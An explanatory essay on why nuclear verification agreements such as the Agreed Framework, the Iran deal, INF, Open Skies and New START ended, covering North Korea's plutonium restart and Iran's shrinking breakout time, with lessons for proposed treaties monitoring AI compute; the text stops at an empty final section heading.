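# Abandoned verification agreements, proliferation risk and the lessons for AI compute treaties

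## What verification agreements do and how states leave them

Under a verification agreement, states accept checks on whether they keep to stated limits. Governments have used such agreements mainly for nuclear weapons, the uranium and plutonium in them, and the missiles and bombers that carry them. Five well-known agreements on weapons and military openness have broken down, expired or lost their main members since 2002: the 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea; the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA); the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty; the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies; and the 2010 New START treaty, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces.

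When a state leaves an agreement that let others monitor a dangerous capability, what happens to the capability and to others' knowledge of it? The question now also matters for artificial intelligence, because some researchers propose agreements to monitor the computing power used for it. No such treaty exists as of December 2026, so the nuclear cases are the fullest record available.

### Limits and information

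These agreements provide limits, which are promises about a capability, and information, which is what other states learn about that capability. Most of them put both in one text, but the two often don't end together.

Under New START, the flow of information broke down first. The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when both governments halted them because of COVID-19. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. Days later Mallory Stewart, then the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said Washington expected Russia to respect the treaty's ceilings and announce its ballistic missile launches, but to admit no inspectors and stop supplying the twice-yearly data on its forces, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*. The Arms Control Association's *Russia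 Suspends New START* reports that a US compliance report judged that Russia had probably stayed under the warhead ceiling at the end of 2022, but warned that the lack of inspections threatened the US ability to verify this.

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres indefinitely but gave inspection rights for only 13 years. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, it allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, then ten, and none after 2001. For the last 18 years of the ban, each side had to check the other's compliance by its own means.

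Limits can also end before inspections do. Under the Iran deal, whose text forms an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), Iran accepted a cap of 5,060 working centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) at its Natanz site for ten years, and ceilings on the level of enrichment and the size of its stockpile for 15. Inspectors would watch key centrifuge parts for 20 years and the output of Iran's uranium mills for 25. If the deal had run its course, inspectors would have kept tracking the uranium for a decade after the caps on enrichment ended. Open Skies capped no weapons and gave its members only the right to fly over one another and take pictures.

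A state that loses an agreement's limits but still receives the monitoring information can at least see a threat developing, while one that keeps the limits but loses the information has few ways to check whether the other side is complying.

### How states check one another

Monitoring is the collecting of evidence on which a judgement about compliance rests. Governments make the judgement, and they often dispute it.

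In an on-site inspection, people visit a site to count and measure what is there. New START inspectors could visit a missile base and check how many warheads a deployed missile carried (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010, Article XI, "The World and Japan" Database). In a data exchange, each side gives the other a list of what it has and where. Every March and September, the United States and Russia exchanged New START lists that covered facilities, warheads and the missiles and bombers that carried them (U.S. State Department, 2023).

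National technical means are a state's own tools for watching others from outside, chiefly satellites and signals intelligence. They need no permission, but agreements can make them work better. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), as published by the Arms Control Association, forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide missiles from them. For up to three years, it also let each side ask the other to display its missiles at certain bases for longer-range mobile missiles. The host had six hours to open the shelter roofs and bring the missiles and launchers into the open, where they stayed until twelve hours after the request.

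Open Skies flights were a middle ground between an on-site inspection and a satellite pass. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the observing state gave at least 72 hours' notice, and the host could propose changes to the route only for safety. The cameras could distinguish objects 30 centimetres apart, which is coarser than the best commercial satellite images. Under the text in Global Affairs Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), any member could ask for copies of the pictures, which made the flights useful to countries without spy satellites.

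These methods depend on one another. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains why even a dishonest declaration helps the other side. If Russia reported only a national total of its long-range missiles, an inspector would need information on many bases to catch a lie. If Russia reported a number for each base, a single visit could be enough. So a state that stops exchanging data also makes any remaining inspections less useful.

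Baker found no known major failure in the strongest monitoring system of each type, including the INF and New START regimes and the fuller version of inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate. That is a good record, though it can include only cheating that somebody discovered. Weaker systems did fail. In the early 1990s Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb at secret sites, because IAEA inspections at the time concentrated on sites that states had declared.

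### Ways out

Exit here means any end to a state's participation, whatever its legal form. The most orderly form is withdrawal under a clause in the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally may not leave a treaty without such a clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it (quoted in Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

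Arms control treaties usually include an "extraordinary events" clause, which lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party must tell the other side what those events are and give notice before the withdrawal takes effect. The notice period was six months under the INF Treaty and three months under New START.

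The leaving state alone judges whether events are extraordinary enough to invoke the clause. In the United States, the president can make that decision without consulting Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. In practice, then, the clause only requires a state to explain its decision and wait before leaving. Other parties can still dispute a withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which nearly all states without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them, has a similar clause, and Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's use of it as legitimate.

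Open Skies had fewer requirements for withdrawal. A member needed only to give six months' notice, without reasons, and the treaty's depositaries (the governments that keep its official records) then had to call a conference to consider the effects. The United States left on 22 November 2020 and Russia on 18 December 2021, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*. The treaty continued among the remaining members, whereas a treaty between two countries ends when either one withdraws.

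A treaty can expire without any state deciding to end it. New START had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia agreed in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2026) said in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that this left no binding limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals for the first time in more than half a century. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that in late September a Kremlin spokesman was still complaining that talks on a replacement should already have begun.

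A state that suspends its participation formally remains a party but stops doing some or all of what it agreed to do. New START had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. Russia suspended its participation anyway, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. Suspension can also defeat the purpose of a notice period. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of its withdrawal from the INF Treaty and suspended its participation, and Russia suspended in response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Neither side considered itself bound during those six months.

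Expelling inspectors is the bluntest and fastest way for a state to leave a verification agreement. North Korea did this in December 2002, when it ordered out the IAEA staff monitoring its frozen reactors.

Breach differs from all of these because a state breaks the terms while still claiming to be bound by them. The United States accused Russia of this for years under the INF Treaty, and Russia denied it. The line between breach and exit can be disputed. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) describes how the State Department concluded in January 2023 that Russia was not complying, and how Putin suspended Russia's participation weeks later. Washington called the suspension legally invalid and regarded Russia's refusal to admit inspectors as a breach, while Moscow regarded it as a lawful pause.

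Two of the five agreements were not treaties ratified by a legislature, and they had no withdrawal clause like the INF Treaty's. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* describes the Agreed Framework as an executive agreement. The Iran deal was a political commitment, an international promise without the legal force of a treaty, and its text refers repeatedly to "voluntary" measures. President Donald Trump was able to take the United States out of it in May 2018 by announcing the withdrawal, with no notice period.

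### Two senses of proliferation

Each of the five cases involves one of two kinds of proliferation risk. Horizontal proliferation means more states acquire a weapon, and vertical proliferation means states that already have the weapon build more or better ones.

The agreements with North Korea and Iran addressed horizontal proliferation. North Korea froze its existing reactors in return for fuel oil and two new reactors of a type less suited to making bombs (Arms Control Association, *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, 2022). The INF Treaty and New START addressed vertical proliferation, since both countries had thousands of warheads and the treaties governed how many they could deploy and on which delivery systems. Open Skies fits neither category well because it affected proliferation only through what its members could see.

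The distinction between horizontal and vertical proliferation affects what counts as damage when an agreement ends. If another state acquires nuclear weapons, others may never be able to undo it, whereas an existing nuclear power that deploys a new missile adds to a danger its rivals already plan for. Horizontal proliferation can also lead to vertical proliferation. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, and everything it has built since is vertical proliferation.

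### AI compute and the case for monitoring it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. For the largest models, it comes from thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. During training, the chips adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy can keep it and run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train.

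The argument for monitoring compute borrows from the nuclear case. Obtaining weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, so inspectors concentrate on the material. Baker argues that large-scale AI training may be possible to monitor in a similar way, because it relies on specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors could locate and check. One possible rule Baker gives is that training must stop if a model's ability to mount cyberattacks reaches a set level. Finke works from a simpler rule, a cap on the compute used to train any one model, and concedes that this would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models under the cap. Baker also acknowledges the comparison's main weaknesses. Uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track, and in 2023 governments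 gave AI security too low a priority to accept burdensome inspections.

### The five agreements

| Agreement | Parties | What it limited | Means of checking | Who left, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework (1994) | United States, North Korea | North Korea's graphite-moderated reactors and reprocessing plant (frozen) | IAEA monitoring of the frozen sites | North Korea expelled inspectors, December 2002 |
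| Iran nuclear deal, JCPOA (2015) | Iran; China, France, Germany, Russia, United Kingdom, United States; European Union | Centrifuges (5,060 at Natanz), enrichment level (3.67%), stockpile (300 kg) | IAEA inspectors, electronic seals, online enrichment measurement | United States, May 2018; Iran dropped its limits in steps from 2019 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia and other successor states) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km (banned) | Inspections until 2001, data exchange, national technical means | United States gave notice and both sides suspended, February 2019; ended 2 August 2019 |
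| Open Skies (signed 1992, in force 2002) | 34 states at its widest | Nothing | Observation flights, with images open to all members | United States, November 2020; Russia, December 2021 |
| New START (2010) | United States, Russia | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers in all | Inspections, twice-yearly data exchange, notifications, national technical means | Russia suspended, February 2023; expired 5 February 2026 |

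## Frozen but not dismantled: North Korea after the Agreed Framework

Reversibility is how quickly and cheaply a state can restore a capability that it gave up or froze. A state that shuts down a reactor but leaves the building, fuel and staff in place can restart it within weeks, while a state that cuts up the reactor and ships the fuel abroad has to build a new one. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea shut down its plutonium plants but dismantled none of them. The plants stood idle for eight years before North Korea started using them again.

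### The bargain of 1994

North Korea made its plutonium at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. A small reactor there, rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, had run since 1986, and a reprocessing plant separated plutonium from its used fuel. According to the National Committee on North Korea's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the two had produced up to 10 kilograms by 1994, possibly enough for one or two crude bombs. North Korea was also building a 50-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon and a 200-megawatt one at nearby Taechon, which would have produced far more plutonium. Siegfried Hecker (2004), in *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, estimated that the small reactor could make about 6 kilograms a year and the two unfinished ones 56 and 220.

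Under the *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (IAEA, 1994), North Korea had one month to freeze its reactors and related facilities, and IAEA inspectors would monitor the freeze. In return, the United States would organise a consortium to supply two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the energy lost to the freeze.

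Critics of the deal pointed out that light-water reactors also produce plutonium. *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle* (2000), edited by David Albright and Kevin O'Neill for the Institute for Science and International Security, includes a calculation that the two new reactors could yield enough for 60 to 65 crude bombs a year. But weapon designers avoid the grade of plutonium these reactors would produce, and the calculation does not account for North Korea being less able to separate plutonium from light-water fuel than from the fuel of its own reactors.

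North Korea's quickest way back to a bomb was the spent fuel it already had in storage. In 1994 it had removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor, which contained an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. American and North Korean technicians packed the rods into 400 steel canisters at the bottom of a pool, finishing in 2000, and the IAEA fitted seals and other devices to reveal any tampering.

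North Korea froze its plants at once, but everything that would have been hard to undo waited on the construction of the light-water reactors, which ran years late. North Korea did not have to open all its nuclear sites to the IAEA until a significant part of the project was complete. The rods would leave the country only when nuclear components for the first new reactor began to arrive, and North Korea would finish dismantling its old reactors only when the whole project was finished. The Arms Control Association notes that the consortium poured the first reactor's concrete in August 2002 and was unlikely to have the reactor running before 2008. The deal collapsed before any of the later steps fell due.

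### From the enrichment dispute to the first test

In October 2002 James Kelly, a senior US diplomat, flew to Pyongyang to accuse North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. American intelligence had found the programme, according to *Going Critical* (2004), a book by the former US officials Joel Wit, Daniel Poneman and Robert Gallucci. Enrichment is a separate route to a bomb that needs neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, so the freeze did not cover it.

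Washington announced that North Korean officials had admitted to the programme at a meeting on 4 October. What they said is still disputed. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korea first denied having made the admission, then conceded that the programme existed when US officials produced new evidence. But in January 2004 North Korean officials told a visiting American delegation that they had no enrichment programme, equipment or scientists, and gave it their own Korean text of their negotiator's remarks.

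The consortium suspended oil shipments in November 2002. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen plants, and the IAEA inspectors it had expelled left on 31 December.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, effective the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea argued that it had already served the notice period, because it had first announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended that decision one day before it took effect. The Agreed Framework also required North Korea to stay in the treaty, so the announcement broke with both agreements.

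North Korea said it began reprocessing the stored rods in mid-January 2003, about two weeks after the inspectors left, and finished by the end of June. It restarted the small reactor in February. Few outsiders believed the reprocessing claim at first, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004), and North Korea seems to have invited the American delegation partly to convince them. One member was Hecker, then a senior fellow at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, who described the visit to the Senate in *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (Hecker, 2004). The reactor was running, and many of the canisters in the pool were open. Hecker picked a closed one at random and had it opened, and it was empty too.

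The hosts then brought out a glass jar that they said held 200 grams of plutonium metal from the stored rods. Hecker held it in a gloved hand and found it heavy and slightly warm, as plutonium would be, and a radiation counter gave a reading. But he could not confirm that the metal was plutonium, let alone that it came from those rods, which would have required measuring its isotopes to establish its age. A year earlier, seals and cameras could have shown whether anyone had touched the fuel.

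The consortium suspended work on the light-water reactors in December 2003 and abandoned it in May 2006. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006 (Congressional Research Service (2007)).

### What the freeze bought

The lowest estimate of what the freeze prevented counts only the reactor that already worked. At 6 kilograms a year, it would have produced about 48 kilograms of plutonium in eight years. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Beyond the Agreed Framework* (2002) assumes 5 kilograms for each bomb, and at that rate the freeze prevented nine or ten bombs.

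Higher estimates include plutonium from the two unfinished reactors. The analyst Leon Sigal wrote that without the freeze the programme could have generated plutonium for at least fifty bombs. According to the Arms Control Association, Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, concluded in 2003 that North Korea could by then have had as many as 100 weapons without the freeze. These figures depend on North Korea finishing the reactors. Albright and O'Neill judged that all three of its reactors could probably have been making weapon-grade plutonium by about 2000.

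They also depend on the capacity of the reprocessing plant, which the estimates tend to leave out. North Korean engineers told Hecker that it could handle 110 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The stored rods weighed 50 tonnes and held 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, so fuel of the same kind would have yielded 55 to 66 kilograms a year at full capacity. Over eight years that comes to 440 to 530 kilograms, or roughly 90 to 105 bombs. Hubbard's figure is therefore close to the most that the existing plant could have supported, assuming enough fuel to run it at full capacity every year from the start. A range of ten to fifty bombs seems more realistic, though North Korea might have enlarged the plant.

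The stored fuel rods should be counted separately. They held enough plutonium for five or six weapons, which the freeze delayed but did not prevent.

### The arsenal since

*North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) estimates that North Korea had no nuclear weapons in 2000, enough material for four to six in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020. Hecker and Serbin consider all these figures highly uncertain, and the CIA had thought since the early 1990s that North Korea might already have one or two weapons. Even so, growth was slow at first compared with the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's warning that North Korea could have 7 to 11 plutonium bombs by late 2003 if it abandoned the freeze.

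The newest estimates are much higher. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that by January 2026 North Korea had probably assembled around 60 warheads and had enough material for at least 90. In August 2026 President Trump put the arsenal at 57 weapons. South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, responded with a range of 80 to 120 (The Korea Times, *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026), but later explained that this came from a private research institute (Prokerala, *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). The two figures may differ partly because they count different things, since Trump's is close to the estimate of assembled warheads and Ahn's range fits the estimate of material.

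The IAEA has had no access to North Korea since 2009, so it cannot narrow the range through inspections. It relies on satellite images and open sources, including photographs in North Korean state media. From these it reported a new enrichment building at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). External work on a further extension was complete by late October (The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026)). Satellite images cannot show how many centrifuges are running inside these buildings.

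### Two readings of the collapse

Hecker subtitled his 2021 talk with Serbin "Bad Decisions Led to Bad Consequences". On this reading, the United States had a plutonium programme under seal and made decisions that allowed it to restart. The timing supports this, since North Korea reported starting work on the stored rods, the largest stock of plutonium in the country, within weeks of the inspectors' departure. Nikitin (2010), in *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons*, a Congressional Research Service report, described the weapons programme as plutonium-based from the start and estimated that it had separated 30 to 50 kilograms of plutonium, enough for at least half a dozen bombs.

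The uranium programme was far less advanced in 2002. An unclassified CIA estimate from that year described a centrifuge plant still under construction, which might produce material for two or more weapons a year by the middle of the decade. The United States therefore ended the arrangement that contained an immediate threat in response to one that was still some years off. Some officials wanted to end it anyway. According to the Arms Control Association, John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for".

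The opposing reading is that North Korea had already broken the deal. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it did require North Korea to take steps towards implementing a 1992 declaration with South Korea. As the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* explains, that declaration barred both countries from having enrichment facilities. President George W. Bush argued in March 2003 that the United States had kept its side of the agreement while North Korea was enriching uranium. The previous administration had also suspected this. Joel Wit, who coordinated the deal's implementation at the State Department until 2000, is quoted in the Wikipedia article *Agreed Framework* as saying that the US government knew of the cheating from 1998.

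The later arsenal also supports this reading. For the end of 2020, Hecker and Serbin estimated 25 to 48 kilograms of plutonium and, with much less confidence, 650 to 900 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. At 5 kilograms per bomb, the plutonium would be enough for five to ten bombs in an arsenal of about 45, so most of the arsenal probably depends on enriched uranium, which the freeze did not cover. Inspectors watched the plants named in the agreement, while the enrichment work was elsewhere. The same weakness had let Iraq hide its programme from the IAEA a decade earlier.

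Sigal replies that Washington broke its word first, because it got the freeze at the outset and then failed to deliver the rewards. The record partly supports this. Both sides agreed to begin reducing trade barriers within three months, but the United States did not ease its main sanctions until June 2000. The reactors were also late, in part because Congress resisted paying for the deal, though North Korea's 1998 missile test caused delays too.

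North Korea very probably did cheat, but that does not settle whether ending the deal was wise. The freeze and the cheating concerned different plants, and removing the seals on the plutonium did nothing to stop the centrifuges. The strongest argument for ending the deal is that staying in would have meant sending oil every year to a government that was building a second route to the bomb, possibly with the same uranium arsenal as the result. Nobody can rule that out, but that arsenal would not have included the 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium from the rods, and it would probably have come later.

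In February 2007 the Bush administration agreed to a new freeze. Senator Joseph Biden complained that this was virtually the deal Bush had rejected in 2002, and that North Korea's programme was now far more dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea pact marks major shift for Bush*. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, maintained that the United States was negotiating from a much better position than in 1994. On the nuclear material alone, Biden was right, because a freeze holds a programme at whatever level it has reached, and by 2007 North Korea had separated the plutonium and tested a bomb.

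### Restarting and rebuilding

A country can restart a frozen facility faster than it can rebuild a destroyed one. North Korea's reprocessing plant at Yongbyon allows a rough comparison. Construction began in 1986, and the main parts were finished by 1990. By North Korea's account, restarting the plant after eight idle years took weeks, plus three months to install the equipment for turning the product into metal. If North Korea had demolished the plant in 1994, it might have needed years to get back to the same point.

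North Korean engineers said the 50-megawatt reactor was within a year of completion when work stopped in 1994. When Hecker drove past in 2004, the concrete had cracked, the steel exhaust tower was badly corroded, and the site's director was dismayed at its condition. Nobody had agreed to destroy the reactor, but ten years without work had ruined much of it. The halt has had a lasting effect on North Korea's plutonium production. The two unfinished reactors would together have produced about 276 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the country's entire stock in 2020 was at most about a sixth of that.

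Rebuilding is also harder to hide. Hecker judged that North Korea could not raise its plutonium output much above 6 kilograms a year without a major construction project, which would be difficult to carry out in secret. Restarting an existing plant gives outsiders far less warning. North Korea also had little left to lose by restarting once the oil shipments had stopped.

Dismantling a plant does not remove the knowledge of the people who ran it. By North Korea's account, the staff at Yongbyon went straight back to reprocessing after an eight-year halt. In 2004 they competently answered every technical question Hecker asked them about it. If the plant had been dismantled, they could probably have built a second one in less time than the first took.

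The negotiators planned for dismantling but left it until last, because the rods and reactors were North Korea's main bargaining chips. North Korea was unlikely to give them up before it had received something equally hard to take back. A finished power station would have been harder to take back than oil shipments, which could stop in a month, but the consortium had got no further than pouring concrete.

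## Breakout time: Iran's enrichment after the United States left the nuclear deal

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear bomb. American officials used it as their main measure of the 2015 Iran deal. By published estimates, Iran's breakout time was two to three months before the deal, about a year while Iran kept to the limits, and less than a week by May 2025. Iran, like North Korea, had kept its plants and engineers, so its government could abandon the limits as quickly as it chose.

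### What the estimate measures

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share by removing the heavier uranium-238. Power reactors typically need less than 5%, and weapons use about 90%. Analysts usually use the IAEA's figure for one bomb, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in uranium enriched to 20% or more. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, or JINSA (2022), a Washington group critical of the deal, uses 20 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. It says the time needed depends on how much enriched uranium a state already has, how far it has enriched it, how many centrifuges it can run and how efficient they are.

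Most of the work of producing weapons-grade uranium is done by the time it reaches 20% enrichment. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 20%, centrifuges must remove about 965 of the other atoms, leaving 35. To go from 20% to 90%, which is weapons grade, they need to remove only about 27 more. This simplifies the real calculation, because some uranium-235 is lost with the waste, but the proportions are about right. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), reaching 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade.

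Analysts often calculate a worst-case breakout time, and they disagree about how well Iran's centrifuges work. More than a decade of IAEA data covers the IR-1, Iran's oldest centrifuge. The newer models have no comparable public record, so breakout estimates became less precise as Iran installed more of them.

### What the estimate leaves out

Once Iran had enough enriched gas for a bomb, it would still have to turn the gas into metal, make a core, build the explosive system around it and fit the result to a missile. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, estimated that this would take another 6 to 18 months. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that, when the deal was concluded, US intelligence estimated it would take a year, and that a State Department official gave about the same figure in 2022. General Mark Milley, then the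 top US military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months", without explaining why.

The American estimate assumed that Iran could work on the weapon and the uranium at the same time. If the weapon takes a year, the whole job takes about a year, whether the uranium takes two or three months or, under the deal, a year. By that estimate, the deal added nothing to the total time. It did slow enrichment, the part that outsiders could watch, which mattered because weapon design is much easier to hide. If Iran had finished the design in secret, enrichment would have been the only step left to catch. Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official under President Barack Obama, wrote that the one-year goal was meant to leave time for an international response.

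The estimates also cover only the plants that Iran has declared. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* judged that Tehran would probably use secret sites instead, since the IAEA would almost certainly detect an attempt at the known ones. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* calls this a "sneak-out". A longer breakout time does little to prevent one, and the deal guarded against it through wider inspections, including access to undeclared sites. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described any evidence of secret enrichment.

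A short breakout time does not show that a government wants a bomb. In March 2022 a State Department official put Iran's breakout time at as little as a week, and three years later US intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a bomb.

### The limits of 2015

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), the deal between Iran and the E3/EU+3 (six powers and the European Union), set limits that took effect on 16 January 2016. It capped Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges. That much gas contains 202.8 kilograms of uranium. At the permitted 3.67% enrichment, only about 7.4 kilograms of that is uranium-235, less than a third of the amount needed for one bomb. To make a bomb, Iran would therefore have had to start mostly from natural uranium.

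Iran would also have had to use its least efficient machines. It had been running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges before the negotiations, and the deal limited it to enriching with 5,060 for ten years. Another 1,044 stayed at Fordow, its second enrichment plant, where the deal prohibited uranium enrichment for 15 years. Iran did not have to destroy the surplus machines, which included more advanced ones, but stored them at Natanz under IAEA monitoring.

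The deal allowed Iran to test small numbers of its more advanced centrifuges, the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8, as long as it remixed the output so that no enriched uranium built up. From January 2024 it could manufacture up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, but until January 2026 it had to leave out the rotors, the spinning tubes that do the separating. US officials calculated that the deal's combined limits would keep breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years.

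### From compliance to 60%

Iran stayed within the deal's limits for a year after the United States withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In January 2019 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, still estimated Iran's breakout time at about 12 months.

On 8 May 2019 President Hassan Rouhani said that Iran would no longer observe the stockpile cap and that, unless the remaining parties delivered sanctions relief within 60 days, it would also exceed the enrichment cap, according to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*. On 1 July the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) recorded the first breach, 205.0 kilograms of uranium against the permitted 202.8. A week later Iran was enriching to about 4.5%, by its own account to the IAEA (2019). The United States Institute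 of Peace judged that the breaches up to August were reversible and made no significant difference to breakout time.

Iran then took more significant steps. It began enriching at Fordow in November 2019 and announced in January 2020 that it would accept no further operational limits, though it promised to keep cooperating with inspectors. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kilograms of uranium enriched to between 2% and 4.5%, and the Arms Control Association put breakout time at three to six months. Iran was running several hundred advanced centrifuges and just over 6,100 IR-1s. The deal had let it keep almost exactly that many IR-1s at Natanz and Fordow, so it had only needed to restart the idle ones.

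Iran's parliament then passed a law requiring the country to go further. In a letter of 31 December 2020 to the IAEA (2021), Iran cited the law as its reason for enriching uranium to 20%, and production began at Fordow four days later. In February 2021 inspectors verified 3.6 grams of uranium metal from an Iranian laboratory, according to the IAEA. Iran said it wanted the metal for reactor fuel, but bomb cores are also made of metal, and the deal had ruled out such work for 15 years. On 23 February Iran stopped carrying out its remaining commitments under the deal.

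In April an explosion damaged the underground plant at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days Iran was enriching uranium towards 60% in a smaller plant above ground. The IAEA verified the start on 17 April, when Iran declared an enrichment level of 55.3%.

In March 2022 a State Department official put Iran's breakout time at one week, and in early 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, put it at about 12 days, according to the International Business Times' *Iran Can Make Material For One Nuclear Bomb In Just 12 Days*. The longer estimate probably does not mean Iran had slowed down, since officials can reach different figures from slightly different assumptions. By then the estimate could not fall much further, and the size of Iran's stock of enriched uranium had become the better guide.

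In December 2024 Iran began feeding 20% uranium, rather than 5%, into the Fordow machines that made its 60% material, which raised their output to more than 34 kilograms a month. The IAEA estimated Iran's stock of 60% uranium at 274.8 kilograms in February 2025 and 408.6 in mid-May, an increase of about 41 kilograms a month. Iran was adding about one bomb's worth every month, counting a bomb as 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is roughly what 42 kilograms of 60% uranium contains.

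On 13 June 2025, when Israel began striking its nuclear sites, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but that it did not mean Iran had one (Liechtenstein, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, 2025). In total Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, nearly 49 times the deal's cap, and more than 20,000 installed centrifuges. Outsiders have been unable to establish how much of this survived the 2025 strikes and further ones in 2026.

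### Between two inspections

The IAEA's standard practice is to check highly enriched uranium about once a month. If Iran started a breakout at a declared plant just after inspectors left, and they noticed at their next visit, other governments' warning time would be the breakout time minus the gap between visits. For 2016 the monthly gap is only a comparison, because Iran was then making no highly enriched uranium and inspectors could enter its enrichment plants daily.

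| Date | Published breakout time | Warning with daily visits | Warning with monthly visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 12 months | About 364 days | About 335 days |
| June 2020 | 3 months (low end of the range) | About 89 days | About 60 days |
| May 2025 | 7 days ("probably less than one week") | At most 6 days | None: Iran finishes at least 23 days before the visit |

A country can complete a breakout between two inspections if the breakout takes less time than the gap between them. With monthly inspections, this became possible for Iran sometime between June 2020 and March 2022. By 2025, Iran would not have needed to time its start carefully, because it could have started on about 23 of the 30 possible days and finished before the next inspection.

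Inspectors visited Fordow more often than once a month. Two consecutive IAEA reports give 28 May and 10 June 2025 as the dates of the latest visits, though there may have been others in between. A one-week breakout would still fit into those 13 days. Daily access, which Iran ended in 2021, would have prevented such a long gap between visits, but it would have left other governments at most six days to act. JINSA argues that a breakout time under two months could strain the ability of the United States and its partners to detect a breakout and respond. Frequent inspections therefore cannot make up for a very short breakout time, although satellites or intelligence might give an earlier warning, and Iran would still have had to build the weapon.

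### Whether the exit caused the growth

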